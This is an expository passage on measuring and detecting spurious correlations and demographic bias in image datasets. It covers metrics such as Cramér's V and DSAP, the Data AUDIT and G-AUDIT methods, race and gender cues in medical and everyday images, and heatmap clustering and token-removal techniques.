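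For stereotypical bias, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues recommend V because it is easy to interpret. For representational bias, they suggest the effective number of species, a measure from ecology of how many equally large groups would be as diverse as the actual groups. In AffectNet, this number is 2.0 out of 2 for gender and 3.2 out of 7 for race. They also suggest adding a measure of how even the groups are in size.

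The agreement is probably not this close on every dataset. Nearly all of these datasets have the same seven classes, and the attributes always have the same categories, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the number of categories. The 17 statistics also did not include the odds ratio, which can behave very differently from V, as the deletion of waterbirds shows.

For single cells, the same researchers prefer Ducher's Z to normalised PMI. Z divides the gap between the actual and expected share by the largest gap that the row and column totals allow. One dataset had no people over 70 in the disgust class and very few in the fear class. Normalised PMI gave these cells −1 and −0.22, although the two shortages are almost equally severe. Z gave −1 and −0.9. For the blond men in CelebA, Z is −0.86 and normalised PMI is −0.42. Z therefore seems better for judging how severe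 a shortage is, but these examples don't show which statistic is better for searching through thousands of labels.

The comparison also found that laboratory datasets had few kinds of people but usually little stereotypical bias, because each volunteer typically acted out every emotion. Datasets from internet searches had a wider range of people but more stereotypical bias.

The study labels V below 0.1 as weak, from 0.1 to 0.3 as medium and from 0.3 to 0.5 as strong when one of the variables has two categories, with lower limits for larger tables. AffectNet's 0.19 for gender is therefore medium. These limits come from a statistics handbook for the behavioural sciences, not from experiments with image classifiers, so they do not show how much a model will use the attribute.

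### Measuring similarity instead

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *DSAP*, propose a different approach, which compares the make-up of two sets of images. First, a model estimates the demographic group of each person, and the shares of the groups form a profile of each set. The similarity of two profiles is then

S = 1 − ½ Σ |p_g − p′_g|

where p_g and p′_g are the shares of group g in the two sets. Identical profiles score 1, and profiles with no group in common score 0.

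DSAP measures stereotypical bias by comparing the group proportions in each class with those in the rest of the dataset, then averaging the scores. In AffectNet, women make up 28% of the angry faces and 53% of the others, so the angry class scores 1 − ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.75. The happy class scores 0.83 and the other five score between 0.93 and 0.99, for an average of 0.90. Each class has equal weight, so a rare class affects this average more than it affects V. For Waterbirds, the score is 0.10.

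DSAP measures representational bias by comparing the whole dataset with an ideal one. The ideal dataset can have equal shares of every group or follow another distribution, such as the age distribution of the world's population. The same formula can also compare two datasets, or the training images with the images a model is used on.

On the 20 facial-expression datasets, the stereotypical score tracked V fairly well, with R² (the share of variation in one that the other explains) above 0.8 for every attribute. The average score was 0.91 for stereotypical bias and 0.46 for representational bias. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues take this as evidence that stereotypical bias is the weaker of the two in these datasets.

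The two scores share a scale but may not be comparable. A perfect representational score for age requires equal numbers of babies, people in their twenties and people over 70, a balance few people collecting facial expressions would aim for. The stereotypical score is an average over seven classes, so six classes with little skew can mask one that is badly skewed.

### Attributes predicted from faces

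The gender and race counts for AffectNet come from FairFace, a model and dataset that Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) created to predict these attributes equally well for different groups. They collected 108,501 faces, mostly from the photo site Flickr, and asked three online workers to judge each person's race, gender and age group. They accepted a label if at least two workers agreed, and later rechecked labels that differed from a trained model's predictions. The labels therefore record how strangers perceived each person rather than how that person identifies.

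Dominguez-Catena and colleagues report that FairFace is at least 92.0% accurate for gender and at least 75.4% accurate for race across several datasets. In the *DSAP* study, it mislabeled some people as Southeast Asian in a dataset of only Japanese women, and some as non-Indian in a dataset of only Indians.

The effect of such mistakes on V depends on whether they are related to the class. Mistakes unrelated to the class make a correlation look weaker but do not create one. For example, if FairFace gets the gender wrong for 8% of women and 8% of men, whatever their expression, every difference between classes in the measured share of women is 84% of its true size (0.92 + 0.92 − 1 = 0.84). AffectNet's true V would then be about 0.23 instead of the measured 0.19.

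Model mistakes that depend on the class can create or exaggerate a correlation. For example, if the model tends to mistake smiling men for women, the happy class will seem to contain more women than it does. Kärkkäinen and Joo found that FairFace's gender accuracy differs by less than one percentage point between men and women and between White and non-White people. For AffectNet, however, it matters more whether accuracy differs between smiling and angry faces. Using the same model on every dataset, as DSAP does, makes the datasets easier to compare but does not remove these errors.

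Most of the correlation in AffectNet is probably real rather than a result of FairFace's mistakes, unless FairFace does much worse on AffectNet than elsewhere. If every emotion really had the same share of women, FairFace would have to be wrong on at least 8.4% of the images, and all of those mistakes would have to go in the direction that produces the pattern. With an accuracy of 92%, it would be wrong on only 8% of the images, and some of those mistakes would surely cancel out.

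Human annotators make mistakes that depend on the class too. In *REVISE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) examined people who appeared too small in Open Images photos for anyone to tell their gender. Annotators had labelled 69% of them as male, especially in scenes such as outdoor sports fields. A table based on these labels would overstate the correlation between sport and men.

### Brightness, blur and other image properties

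Software can calculate some attributes directly from the image, such as brightness, blur or aspect ratio. These are worth checking because a network can easily learn them. Deepchecks' *Property Label Correlation*, the documentation of a data-checking tool, describes how the tool scores one property at a time:

1. It keeps only the property and the label, and drops images with missing values.
2. It takes a sample of 5,000 images by default.
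3. It divides the sample into four parts and trains a decision tree, a simple model made of yes-or-no rules, to predict the label from the property, testing it on data left out of training.
4. It measures the tree's F1 score, which combines how many members of a class a model finds with how often it is right when it names that class.
5. It compares this with the F1 score of always guessing the most common class: (F1 of tree − F1 of guess) / (1 − F1 of guess).

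A result of 0 means the property is useless for predicting the label, and 1 means it predicts the label perfectly. In a demonstration with ten photographs of wolves and ten of dogs, brightness and greenness scored highly because the wolves stood in snow and the dogs on grass.

The same calculation can be applied to any attribute, but it misses a correlation when the same class is the most common in every group. For the background in Waterbirds it gives about 0.85, if F1 is averaged over the classes in proportion to their size. For sex in CelebA it gives 0, because most women and most men are not blond, so the tree predicts "not blond" for everyone, as the simple guess does. Gender in AffectNet also scores 0, because "happy" is the most common label for both men and women. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an attribute is harmless, especially when one class is much more common than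 the others.

Deepchecks' *Property Label Correlation Change* describes a related check that compares the scores in the training and test sets. By default, it warns if the scores differ by more than 0.2 or if the training score is above 0.7. The second limit is important because a random split leaves the same correlation in both sets, so the difference would be close to zero.

Cleanlab, another data-checking package, has a tool called Datalab that scores each image for darkness, brightness, blur, low information, greyscale, and unusual size and shape. It then gives each property a score, with lower scores meaning a stronger relation to the label. Aditya and Snorrason, in *Automatically catching spurious correlations in ML datasets*, tested it on photographs of chicken wings and French fries after darkening all the chicken wings. Darkness scored 0.03, while greyscale scored 0.50 and unusual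 size 0.52.

These numbers look like the error rate of a model that sees only one property, since guessing between two equally common classes is wrong half the time. If so, darkness alone was enough to classify about 97% of the images correctly. Low information scored 0.09 and brightness 0.22, probably because darkening an image also changes those properties. A single cause can therefore produce several warnings. The classifier trained on the darkened images was right on about 50% of normal photographs, compared with about 75% for one trained on unaltered images.

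REVISE, the tool that Wang and colleagues built, searches more widely, using whatever annotations the images have to find patterns involving objects, people and places. In COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, it found that people appear more often with cake or hot dogs than with broccoli or oranges. It leaves the user to decide which patterns are a problem, which makes sense because that depends on the task, which the counts don't record. REVISE uses other models to add some information, such as the type of scene, but it can compare men and women only if someone has labelled them. *GELDA* (2023) describes a tool that instead uses language and vision models to suggest attributes and label the images.

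### Is it just chance?

A permutation test measures how much correlation chance alone would produce in a dataset. It keeps the labels in place, shuffles the attribute values among the images, and recalculates V. This is repeated thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a V at least as high as the original, and it estimates the probability of getting so strong a correlation by chance.

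Suppose snow appears in eight of ten wolf photographs and three of ten dog photographs. V is a seemingly large 0.50, but about 7% of shuffles would produce a V at least that high. If several images show the same person or animal, the test should shuffle individuals instead of images. One of the facial-expression datasets has 213 images of only ten women, so it contains much less independent evidence than 213 images of different people would.

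Larger tables produce higher values of V by chance. With seven classes, seven attribute values and 210 images, V would typically be about 0.17 even if class and attribute were unrelated. That is above the study's threshold of 0.12 for a medium association in a table of this size.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues deliberately do not correct for chance in their comparison of metrics. They argue that a model learns from one particular dataset, so the correlation in that dataset is what matters. This is right if the aim is to find out what a model could learn, because a model can learn a chance correlation too. But one has to rule out chance to find out whether the correlation comes from how the images were collected, or whether new images will show the same pattern.

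Testing many attributes at once makes false alarms more likely. If none of 20,000 attributes were related to the label, about 1,000 would still have p-values below 0.05. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0000025. This threshold is often too strict when the attributes overlap, as "eye shadow" and "mascara" do. An alternative is to shuffle the labels, calculate V for every attribute, and record only the highest value. Repeating this shows how high the largest V would get by chance.

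In a very large dataset, even a tiny correlation can be statistically significant. With CelebA's 162,770 images, any V above about 0.005 has a p-value below 0.05, so almost every attribute passes the test. The size of the correlation and its margin of error are more informative than the p-value. If the images are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 14.6 to 16.3 in CelebA and 264 to 488 in Waterbirds. The 56 waterbirds on land account for nearly three quarters of the variance of the log odds ratio in Waterbirds.

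## Can a model read the attribute from the image?

An image classifier normally receives only the pixels, so a correlated attribute is a risk only if the image reveals it. If a hospital gives malignant images even file numbers and benign images odd ones, the file number predicts the diagnosis perfectly, but the classifier can't use it unless it appears in the image, for example printed in a corner.

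*Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring an attribute's utility and detectability before anyone trains a model for the task. Utility is how much information the attribute gives about the label, and detectability is how well a network can infer the attribute from the image. An attribute that scores high on both is a potential shortcut, unless it is a legitimate basis for the diagnosis.

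### The Data AUDIT procedure

The procedure treats one attribute at a time:

1. Calculate the utility, which is the mutual information between attribute and label, adjusted for chance and for how uncertain each of them is to begin with.
2. Divide the images into parts, usually three. Train a network on two parts to predict the attribute from the image, and apply it to the remaining part. After three rounds, every image has a prediction from a network that never saw it in training.
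3. Calculate the detectability, which is how much the predicted attribute Â tells about the true attribute A when the label Y is already known: I(Â; A | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y), where H is uncertainty in bits.
4. Run a permutation test on the detectability, shuffling the attribute values only among images with the same label. If the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the attribute counts as detectable.

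The third step holds the label fixed because a network can predict an attribute that is not in the image. For example, a spreadsheet might list 1,000 malignant and 1,000 benign images, with a tick next to 800 of the malignant ones and 200 of the benign ones. A network that recognises malignancy perfectly can predict "tick" for every malignant image and "no tick" for every benign one. It will be right 80% of the time, with an AUC of 0.80, and its predictions will carry 0.28 bits of information about the ticks. But it makes the same prediction for every image with the same label, so within each label it cannot separate the images with a tick from those without one, and the detectability is zero.

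Pavlak and colleagues tested this on HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 close-up images of skin lesions from two sites. They removed repeated images of the same lesion, which left 7,387, and grouped the seven diagnoses into malignant and benign. They then invented an "invisible artefact", a random label that correlated with malignancy but changed nothing in the images. When the correlation was reasonably strong, networks predicted the artefact well above chance. When the researchers held the diagnosis fixed, the confidence interval for detectability included zero every time.

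A test with no false positives could still be too strict to detect real traces. To check this, Pavlak and colleagues added random noise to some images and made it fainter until people could no longer see it. They added the noise regardless of diagnosis, so an ordinary AUC was a fair measure of whether a network could detect it.

| Standard deviation of the noise | AUC for finding it | Detectability | Percentile among shuffles |
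|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.997 to 1.0 | 100th |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.050 | 100th |
| 0.001 | 0.53 | 0.000 | 9th |
| No noise | 0.52 | 0.000 | 60th |

Holding the label fixed therefore reduced sensitivity only slightly. The row for 0.01 also shows that a low detectability score can be misleading. The score there is only 0.05 on a scale that ends at 1, but the network ranked a noisy image above a clean one 71% of the time, and the shuffles confirm that this was not luck.

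### Do the scores predict a loss of accuracy?

Pavlak and colleagues next trained models to recognise malignancy on images with artefacts they had inserted themselves. This let them build a worst-case test set, in which every benign image has the artefact and no malignant image does. With heavy JPEG compression as the artefact, the AUC on this set fell quickly as utility rose and ended below 0.5, worse than guessing. So these models were relying more on the compression than on the lesion.

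The permutation test flagged 32 of the 36 tested combinations of artefact and correlation strength as detectable. The other four all involved very light JPEG compression, which the malignancy models did not exploit either. It changed their AUC by only 0.0003 on average.

The loss of AUC in these trials was the difference in AUC between a test set with the same correlation as the training set and the worst-case set. It grew with utility. Detectability fell as utility rose, which makes it hard to compare attributes with different utilities. This is partly because detectability can't exceed the uncertainty about the attribute that remains once the diagnosis is known. That uncertainty is 0.72 bits if 80% of malignant and 20% of benign images carry an artefact, but only 0.08 bits if the shares are 99% and 1%.

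Pavlak and colleagues therefore compared artefacts with the same utility. At each of five utility levels, the more detectable artefacts tended to cause larger losses, with a Kendall's τ (a rank correlation) between 0.72 and 0.80. Without ties, this means that 86% to 90% of pairs of artefacts were in the same order on both measures. The result is encouraging, but each level probably covers only six or seven kinds of artefact, all made by the researchers. Some were obvious and others barely visible, so they were easier to rank than, say, five hospitals with similar scanners would be.

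All the attributes that came with HAM10000 were detectable. Pavlak and colleagues ranked the site an image came from as the greatest concern, followed by skin colour on the Fitzpatrick scale (a six-step scale of skin types), rulers and surgical ink. Site scored higher than the other three on both utility and detectability. They left out age, sex and the lesion's position on the body because these are medically relevant, which cannot be determined from the scores.

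### G-AUDIT

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT. The team is from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. The study has since appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*, according to ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

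G-AUDIT adds a rule that uses the direction of causation to decide when to hold the label fixed. In a set of biopsied lesions, a tumour causes both the label and how the skin looks in the image (Y → X). The label can then leak information about the attribute, as with the invisible artefact, so the audit should hold the label fixed.

When the contents of the data determine the label instead (X → Y), holding the label fixed can make unrelated attributes look correlated. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of two conditions that both cause death. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have severe wounds, 100 have a severe disease, 10 have both, and everyone with either condition dies. Wounds and disease are unrelated, since 10% of patients have the disease whether or not they have wounds. But among the 190 who died, all 90 patients without wounds have the disease, compared with only 10 of the 100 with wounds.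 In an audit of only the patients who died, signs of disease would therefore predict whether a patient had wounds. The same collider bias made young skin predict malignancy in the clinic's photographs.

For many image labels, it is hard to tell whether the label is a cause or an effect of what the image shows. If a doctor considers age as well as the X-ray when making a diagnosis, then age and the visible disease both affect the label, and holding the label fixed will distort the result. For labels that annotators chose by looking at a picture, such as the emotions in AffectNet, the image arguably causes the label. When the direction is unclear, one can calculate detectability with and without holding the label fixed. Drenkow and colleagues did this for medical notes and found fairly small differences.

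To hold the label fixed, G-AUDIT trains a separate network for each class and then pools the predictions. Pooling can make the predictions depend on the label. For the ticks in the spreadsheet, the network for malignant images would learn to always predict "tick" and the one for benign images "no tick", so the pooled predictions would again carry 0.28 bits about the ticks. But if the images do not show an attribute, the information added this way can't exceed the attribute's utility, so it hardly matters when utilities are low.

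They were low in ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin images. Drenkow and colleagues excluded images with missing attributes and again grouped the diagnoses into malignant and benign. The last column below gives the F1 score of the networks that predicted each attribute, averaged with equal weight on each of the attribute's values.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 | 0.952 |
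| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 | 0.918 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 | 0.510 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 | 0.292 |
| Position on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 | 0.288 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 | 0.736 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 | 0.538 |

Year, height and width rank above every attribute of the patient. They are probably proxies for the clinic and the camera, since the width of a photograph doesn't affect whether a patient has melanoma. The networks could infer the original size even though every image had been resized to 224 × 224 pixels, which fits Saleknia and Sabokrou's finding that resizing leaves traces. An audit of only sex and skin colour would have found almost nothing, because neither is strongly related to the diagnosis in this dataset.

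Ranking the attributes by F1 instead of detectability would have put sex well above image width. Guessing already gives an F1 of around 0.5 for an attribute with two equally common values. Width has many values, and errors on a few rare ones can pull down the average. Detectability adjusts for this, but it does not make all attributes comparable. Drenkow and colleagues divided age into 18 five-year bands, so a network that can tell old skin from young but can't identify the right band will score poorly. A model may need only that rough distinction to use age as a shortcut, so the low score for age is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

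### How bad could it be?

A utility of 0.05 means little to most people, so G-AUDIT includes an optional calibration that translates it into a loss of AUC:

1. Insert an obvious artificial marker into the images, such as a watermark in a fixed position, so that it matches the label perfectly.
2. Lower its utility by switching the marker on some of the images, chosen at random.
3. Train a model for the real task on these images.
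4. Test it on images with the same correlation, and again on images where the marker always points to the wrong label.
5. Repeat with other utilities, and read off the difference in AUC at the utility of each real attribute.

For the riskiest attributes in ISIC 2019, the difference was about 0.2. This is a large loss for such a seemingly weak correlation. In a dataset with equal numbers of malignant and benign images, a binary marker with a utility of 0.05 would match the label in only about 63% of the images.

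Drenkow and colleagues call the result an approximate upper bound, and the test is a worst case in two ways. The marker is fully detectable, whereas a real attribute is harder to detect from the image. The test set also reverses the correlation completely, from 63% agreement in the balanced example to none. A clinic with a new camera would be more likely to break the correlation than to reverse it, and the loss would then be smaller than 0.2.

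The figure could also be too low. It applies to one attribute, but year, height and width together may predict the diagnosis better than any one of them alone. It comes from one type of network trained in one way, and another model might rely more on the marker.

### Gender in everyday photographs

Attributes also leave traces in unexpected places in non-medical images. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used COCO and Open Images to train networks to predict whether the people in a photograph were labelled male or female, then removed more and more of the image. The labels record how other people perceived or described the person, and the researchers stress that they do not endorse gender recognition as an application.

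| What the classifier receives (COCO) | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.93 |
| Person on a black background | 0.93 |
| Background, with the person's outline blacked out | 0.80 |
| List of which of 80 kinds of object are present | 0.75 |
| White silhouette on black | 0.75 |
| Background, with a rectangle covering the person | 0.71 |
| White rectangle on black, showing only size and position | 0.58 |
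| Average red, green and blue of the image | 0.58 |

The last row is the most surprising, since a model given only three numbers per photograph does better than chance. On Open Images, the AUC was 0.59 for average colour and 0.63 with a rectangle covering the person. Meister and colleagues suggest that colour works because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear in close-up. In COCO, people labelled female fill 18% of the image on average, compared with 13% for those labelled male.

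With the person covered by a rectangle, a network trained on COCO reached an AUC of 0.61 on Open Images, and one trained on Open Images reached 0.58 on COCO. The cues are therefore not specific to one dataset, although an AUC of 0.58 is weak.

Covering the person is therefore not enough to hide gender from a model. Meister and colleagues also examined a method that learns which pixels to remove to make gender harder to predict, and found that 77% of the pixels it removed were in the background. Some of those pixels show objects that a model may need to recognise.

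These experiments did not hold any class label fixed, so the objects themselves could serve as cues to gender. Skateboards, ties and snowboards were among the objects that best predicted "male", and hair driers, handbags and teddy bears among those that best predicted "female". If the task is to find skateboards, a network that infers gender from a skateboard has not learned a shortcut, because it has to recognise the skateboard first, as with the invisible artefact. But the grass behind the skateboarder could help a model guess "skateboard" without seeing one. The AUC of 0.71 combines both kinds of cue, and only an audit for a particular task can separate them. Meister and colleagues caution that the presence of a cue does not mean a model for some other task will use it, or that anyone will be harmed.

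### Race in medical images

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally believe they cannot do themselves. The study used self-reported race and included only Asian, Black and White patients because other groups were too small or recorded inconsistently. On three large chest X-ray datasets, the networks' AUCs were about 0.97 to 0.99 for each group. They remained between 0.91 and 0.98 when the researchers tested a network on a different hospital's dataset. AUCs were as high as 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms.

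Gichoya and colleagues then ruled out several simple explanations. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the recorded diagnoses with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the X-rays, which mostly show bone, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. In most cases, networks predicted race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole. They could still recognise race in images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

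One of their results does suggest that disease plays a part. When they trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC fell to 0.75. But balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which could also explain the drop.

Ruling out recorded attributes one by one is weaker evidence than it seems, because an X-ray shows far more about a patient's health and build than a body mass index and a list of diagnoses do, and the network can combine many faint cues. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that a combination of features could be partly responsible.

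Later work supports this. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, studied heart ultrasound videos from two American health systems. Their networks recognised sex well but race only modestly, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.60 when trained and tested on one ultrasound view at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center. They then varied how strongly race correlated with sex or age in the training data. The AUC for telling White patients from everyone else was 0.57 when both groups had equal proportions of men and women. It rose to about 0.84, close to the AUC for recognising sex, when all the White patients were men and all the others were women. The network had apparently learned to recognise sex and used it to guess race.

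This shows that a network can predict race from another attribute that correlates with it, but the natural imbalances are much smaller than those Duffy and colleagues created. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5% of the White patients and 54.1% of the Black patients were men. A difference of that size could not raise an AUC to 0.97, so age and sex alone do not explain the results on chest X-rays.

The more promising explanation for X-rays is how they were taken. Technicians X-ray patients from behind, in a fixed position, if they can stand, and bring a portable machine to the bed if they can't. The two methods produce different exposures and angles. If some racial groups are X-rayed in bed more often, these differences will be correlated with race. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) finds that the way X-rays are taken influences models' predictions of race,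 and reports that reducing this influence also made models less likely to miss disease in underserved groups.

*Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether the information about race lies in the grey levels rather than in the anatomy. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that the number of pixels of each shade of grey, without their positions, is enough to identify race. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes differences between sets of X-rays in words, also attributes race recognition largely to non-biological confounders.

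Gichoya and colleagues thought differences in imaging were an unlikely cause, because their networks still worked on data from a single hospital location or a single type of equipment. But patients at one hospital can be X-rayed standing up or in bed, so this does not rule out imaging differences. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) found that collarbones sitting higher relative to the lungs made a classifier less likely to predict that a patient was Black. A panel of experts suggested that bedside imaging might be the reason, but could not find an explanation that fitted all the facts.

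What reveals an attribute in an image matters for an audit, as well as how strongly. If a network recognises race mainly from the patient's position, then position is itself an attribute to audit, and comparing patients X-rayed in the same position would be more informative than another AUC for race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* also points out that even if a network can recognise race from an X-ray, this does not show that a model trained to find disease uses it.

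### What an audit can miss

An audit of utility and detectability covers only the attributes that someone has listed and recorded. It could flag the site in HAM10000 because the dataset records where each image came from, but it could not have found the chest drains in CheXpert, which are not recorded. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit that looks for shortcuts in the internal features of medical imaging models, has the same limitation. Several of its detection methods also flagged every set of random data, which is a good reason to test any such method on an invisible artefact first.

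Testing attributes one at a time can miss a combination. Suppose two clinics of equal size each have equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions. One places a ruler next to only the malignant lesions, and the other next to only the benign ones. Neither the clinic nor the ruler predicts the diagnosis alone, so both have a utility of zero, but together they determine it.

A low detectability score may also reflect the limits of the network, since a larger model might read an attribute that a smaller one missed. Both audits used ResNet18, a fairly small network, partly because larger ones are more prone to memorise their training images.

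High scores do not show that an attribute is illegitimate. Asymmetry, for example, is a classic sign of melanoma. If a dermatologist had recorded whether each lesion in ISIC 2019 was asymmetrical, asymmetry would probably have high utility and high detectability, placing it in the same corner of the chart as the camera. Drenkow and colleagues therefore leave it to medical experts to decide which high-scoring attributes a model should be allowed to use.

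## How are correlations found when nobody has named the attribute?

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues discovered the chest drains because a radiologist looked through a model's mistakes. Nobody can look through ImageNet's million or so images that way, and the audits in the last section test only attributes that someone has already listed. Researchers have therefore built methods that search for unnamed attributes by computer. Depending on the method, the evidence comes from heatmaps, features inside the network, the model's mistakes, the training images behind a prediction, or words that describe the images.

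### Why images and labels are not enough

In general, the problem has no solution. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) argues that for any classifier that makes mistakes, the images can be divided into groups so that worst-group accuracy is zero. Suppose a classifier is right on 950 of 1,000 images. If the 50 images it got wrong form one group and the other 950 form a second, its accuracy is 0% in the first group and 100% in the second. A random division would give an accuracy near 95% in both groups. The 50 images might all come from one camera or might have nothing in common, and the labels alone are not enough to determine which division matters.

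Even knowing the groups would not reveal which correlation is spurious. Without the 240 images in its minority groups, Waterbirds would have 4,555 images, with every waterbird on water and every landbird on land. Labels for the bird and the background would then be identical. A method that receives only images and labels would have to give the same answer whether the task was to recognise birds or habitats, although the spurious feature is different in each case.

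Jain and colleagues think the search is worthwhile anyway, because the groups people care about usually have some structure that an arbitrary list of mistakes lacks. Each method assumes a particular structure. Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, add that all existing methods depend on human knowledge, which is either supplied directly or built into the algorithm.

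### Clustering heatmaps

A heatmap colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to a model's prediction. Checking heatmaps one by one is slow and can mislead, since a model with a shortcut may have sensible heatmaps for all the images that lack the shortcut. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts the heatmaps into clusters instead. It assumes that when a model classifies two images for different reasons, their heatmaps differ. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the steps:

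1. Calculate a heatmap for every image. The usual technique starts with the model's output score and divides it among the units of the previous layer in proportion to their contributions. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, whose values add up to the original score.
2. Shrink the heatmaps, or use the equivalent maps from a deeper layer, and link each one to its nearest neighbours. The link between heatmaps h_i and h_j has the strength s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²), which is close to 1 for similar heatmaps. The number σ sets how quickly the strength falls as they become less similar.
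3. Put the link strengths in a matrix S and calculate L = I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and D holds the total link strength of each heatmap.
4. Take the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. If the heatmaps form two groups with almost no links between them, one of these eigenvectors has roughly one value for every image in the first group and another value for every image in the second.
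5. Cluster the images by these values, or plot them, and have a person decide what each cluster has in common and whether it is a legitimate reason for the prediction.

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on five datasets whose hidden attribute they already knew. They cut four of the datasets down to 1,000 images for training and validation, with only 10 images in one or two of the four cells. The fifth, Follicles, contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles and is naturally imbalanced. The table shows how many of the images that SpRAy placed in a minority cell belonged there.

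| Task | Hidden attribute | Two minority cells | One minority cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares: is a small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background | 10 of 10 and 9 of 11 | 9 of 9 |
| CelebA: is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark | 6 of 30 and 7 of 12 | No usable result |
| CelebA: is the person blond? | Sex | No usable result | No usable result |
| Camelyon17: does the tissue contain cancer? | Hospital, visible as a tint | 8 of 11 in one class, no usable result in the other | 9 of 11 |
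| Follicles: is the follicle growing? | Size of the follicle | 70 of 92 and 92 of 145 | Not tested |

SpRAy worked well only for background brightness, a simple attribute that fills most of the image. Ten images per cell make this a very hard test, and SpRAy might do better with a few hundred. The failure on sex is also hard to interpret, because the models relied on sex less than on the simpler attributes, which left less for SpRAy to find. With two minority cells, worst-group accuracy was 38% on the blond task, compared with 2% on Squares and 7% on the smiling task.

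However, the successes probably overstate how well the method works. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on plots of the data. They also tried many settings, and the choice of network layer mattered most. They knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who did not know could have obtained the same results.

SpRAy may have found two spurious correlations that counted as failures because the test accepted only the planted one as correct. In Camelyon17, it grouped images by a black bar that covered part of the picture and, in this small sample, appeared only in images of healthy tissue. In the blond task, it often grouped people by the colour of the background. Delzer and Bender could not check either correlation because the datasets have no labels for the black bar or the background colour.

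Adebayo and colleagues had already warned of the general problem in 2022 in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. Someone who suspects a watermark can check whether the heatmaps highlight it, but someone without a suspicion has to notice it among everything else the heatmaps highlight. Heatmaps also show which region of an image a model used, but not which attribute in that region. A bright patch over a face could mean that the model used the person's hair, sex or skin colour.

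Counterfactual explanations avoid this last difficulty. A program alters an image as little as possible until the model's prediction changes, and a person looks at what is different. If making the watermark bolder switches the prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" while the mouth stays the same, the model relies on the watermark. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds such images to the training set under their original labels and trains the model further.

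Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other repair methods, all of which received the true cell labels. CFKD had the highest average accuracy across cells on six of the nine dataset versions, which suggests that its altered images often changed the right attribute. But it brought no improvement on Camelyon17 with one minority cell. The comparison also replaced the human judge with a model trained on balanced data, and someone with a real unknown shortcut would not have such a model.

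### Removing patches

A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into patches and represents each one as a token. It still works when some tokens are missing. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use this to find out whether a model relies on the object or its surroundings:

1. Cut an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches and record the model's confidence in the correct class.
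2. Remove one token, run the model again and note how far its confidence falls. Repeat this for every token.
3. Divide the tokens into those inside and those outside the bounding box, a rectangle that an annotator has drawn around the object.
4. Divide the largest fall outside the box by the largest fall inside it. A second version of the score uses the average falls.

If removing part of a watermark lowers the confidence by 10 percentage points, and removing any one patch of the object lowers it by at most 5, the score is 2. A score above 1 means the most important patch lies outside the box.

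Kang and colleagues applied this to the ImageNet validation images, leaving out 11,221 whose boxes filled almost the whole picture. They compared three models with the same architecture but different training. On the 26,317 images that all three classified correctly, the model trained with labels from the start had an average score of 0.64. The other two had first learned from unlabelled images, and their average scores were 0.68 for the one trained with a method called MAE and 0.35 for the one trained with a method called DINO. Training therefore affects how much a model relies on the surroundings, even when its answers are correct.

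Kang and colleagues used the scores to find images in which the models relied on watermarks. They also show mammograms in which the models gave weight to areas outside the breast. But the classes with the highest average scores were those, such as space bar, puck and ping-pong ball, in which the object may fill only a single patch. A high score in these classes may mean only that the object is too small for the model to detect. In the class rapeseed, some boxes surround a few plants and others the whole field, so similar images can have very different scores.

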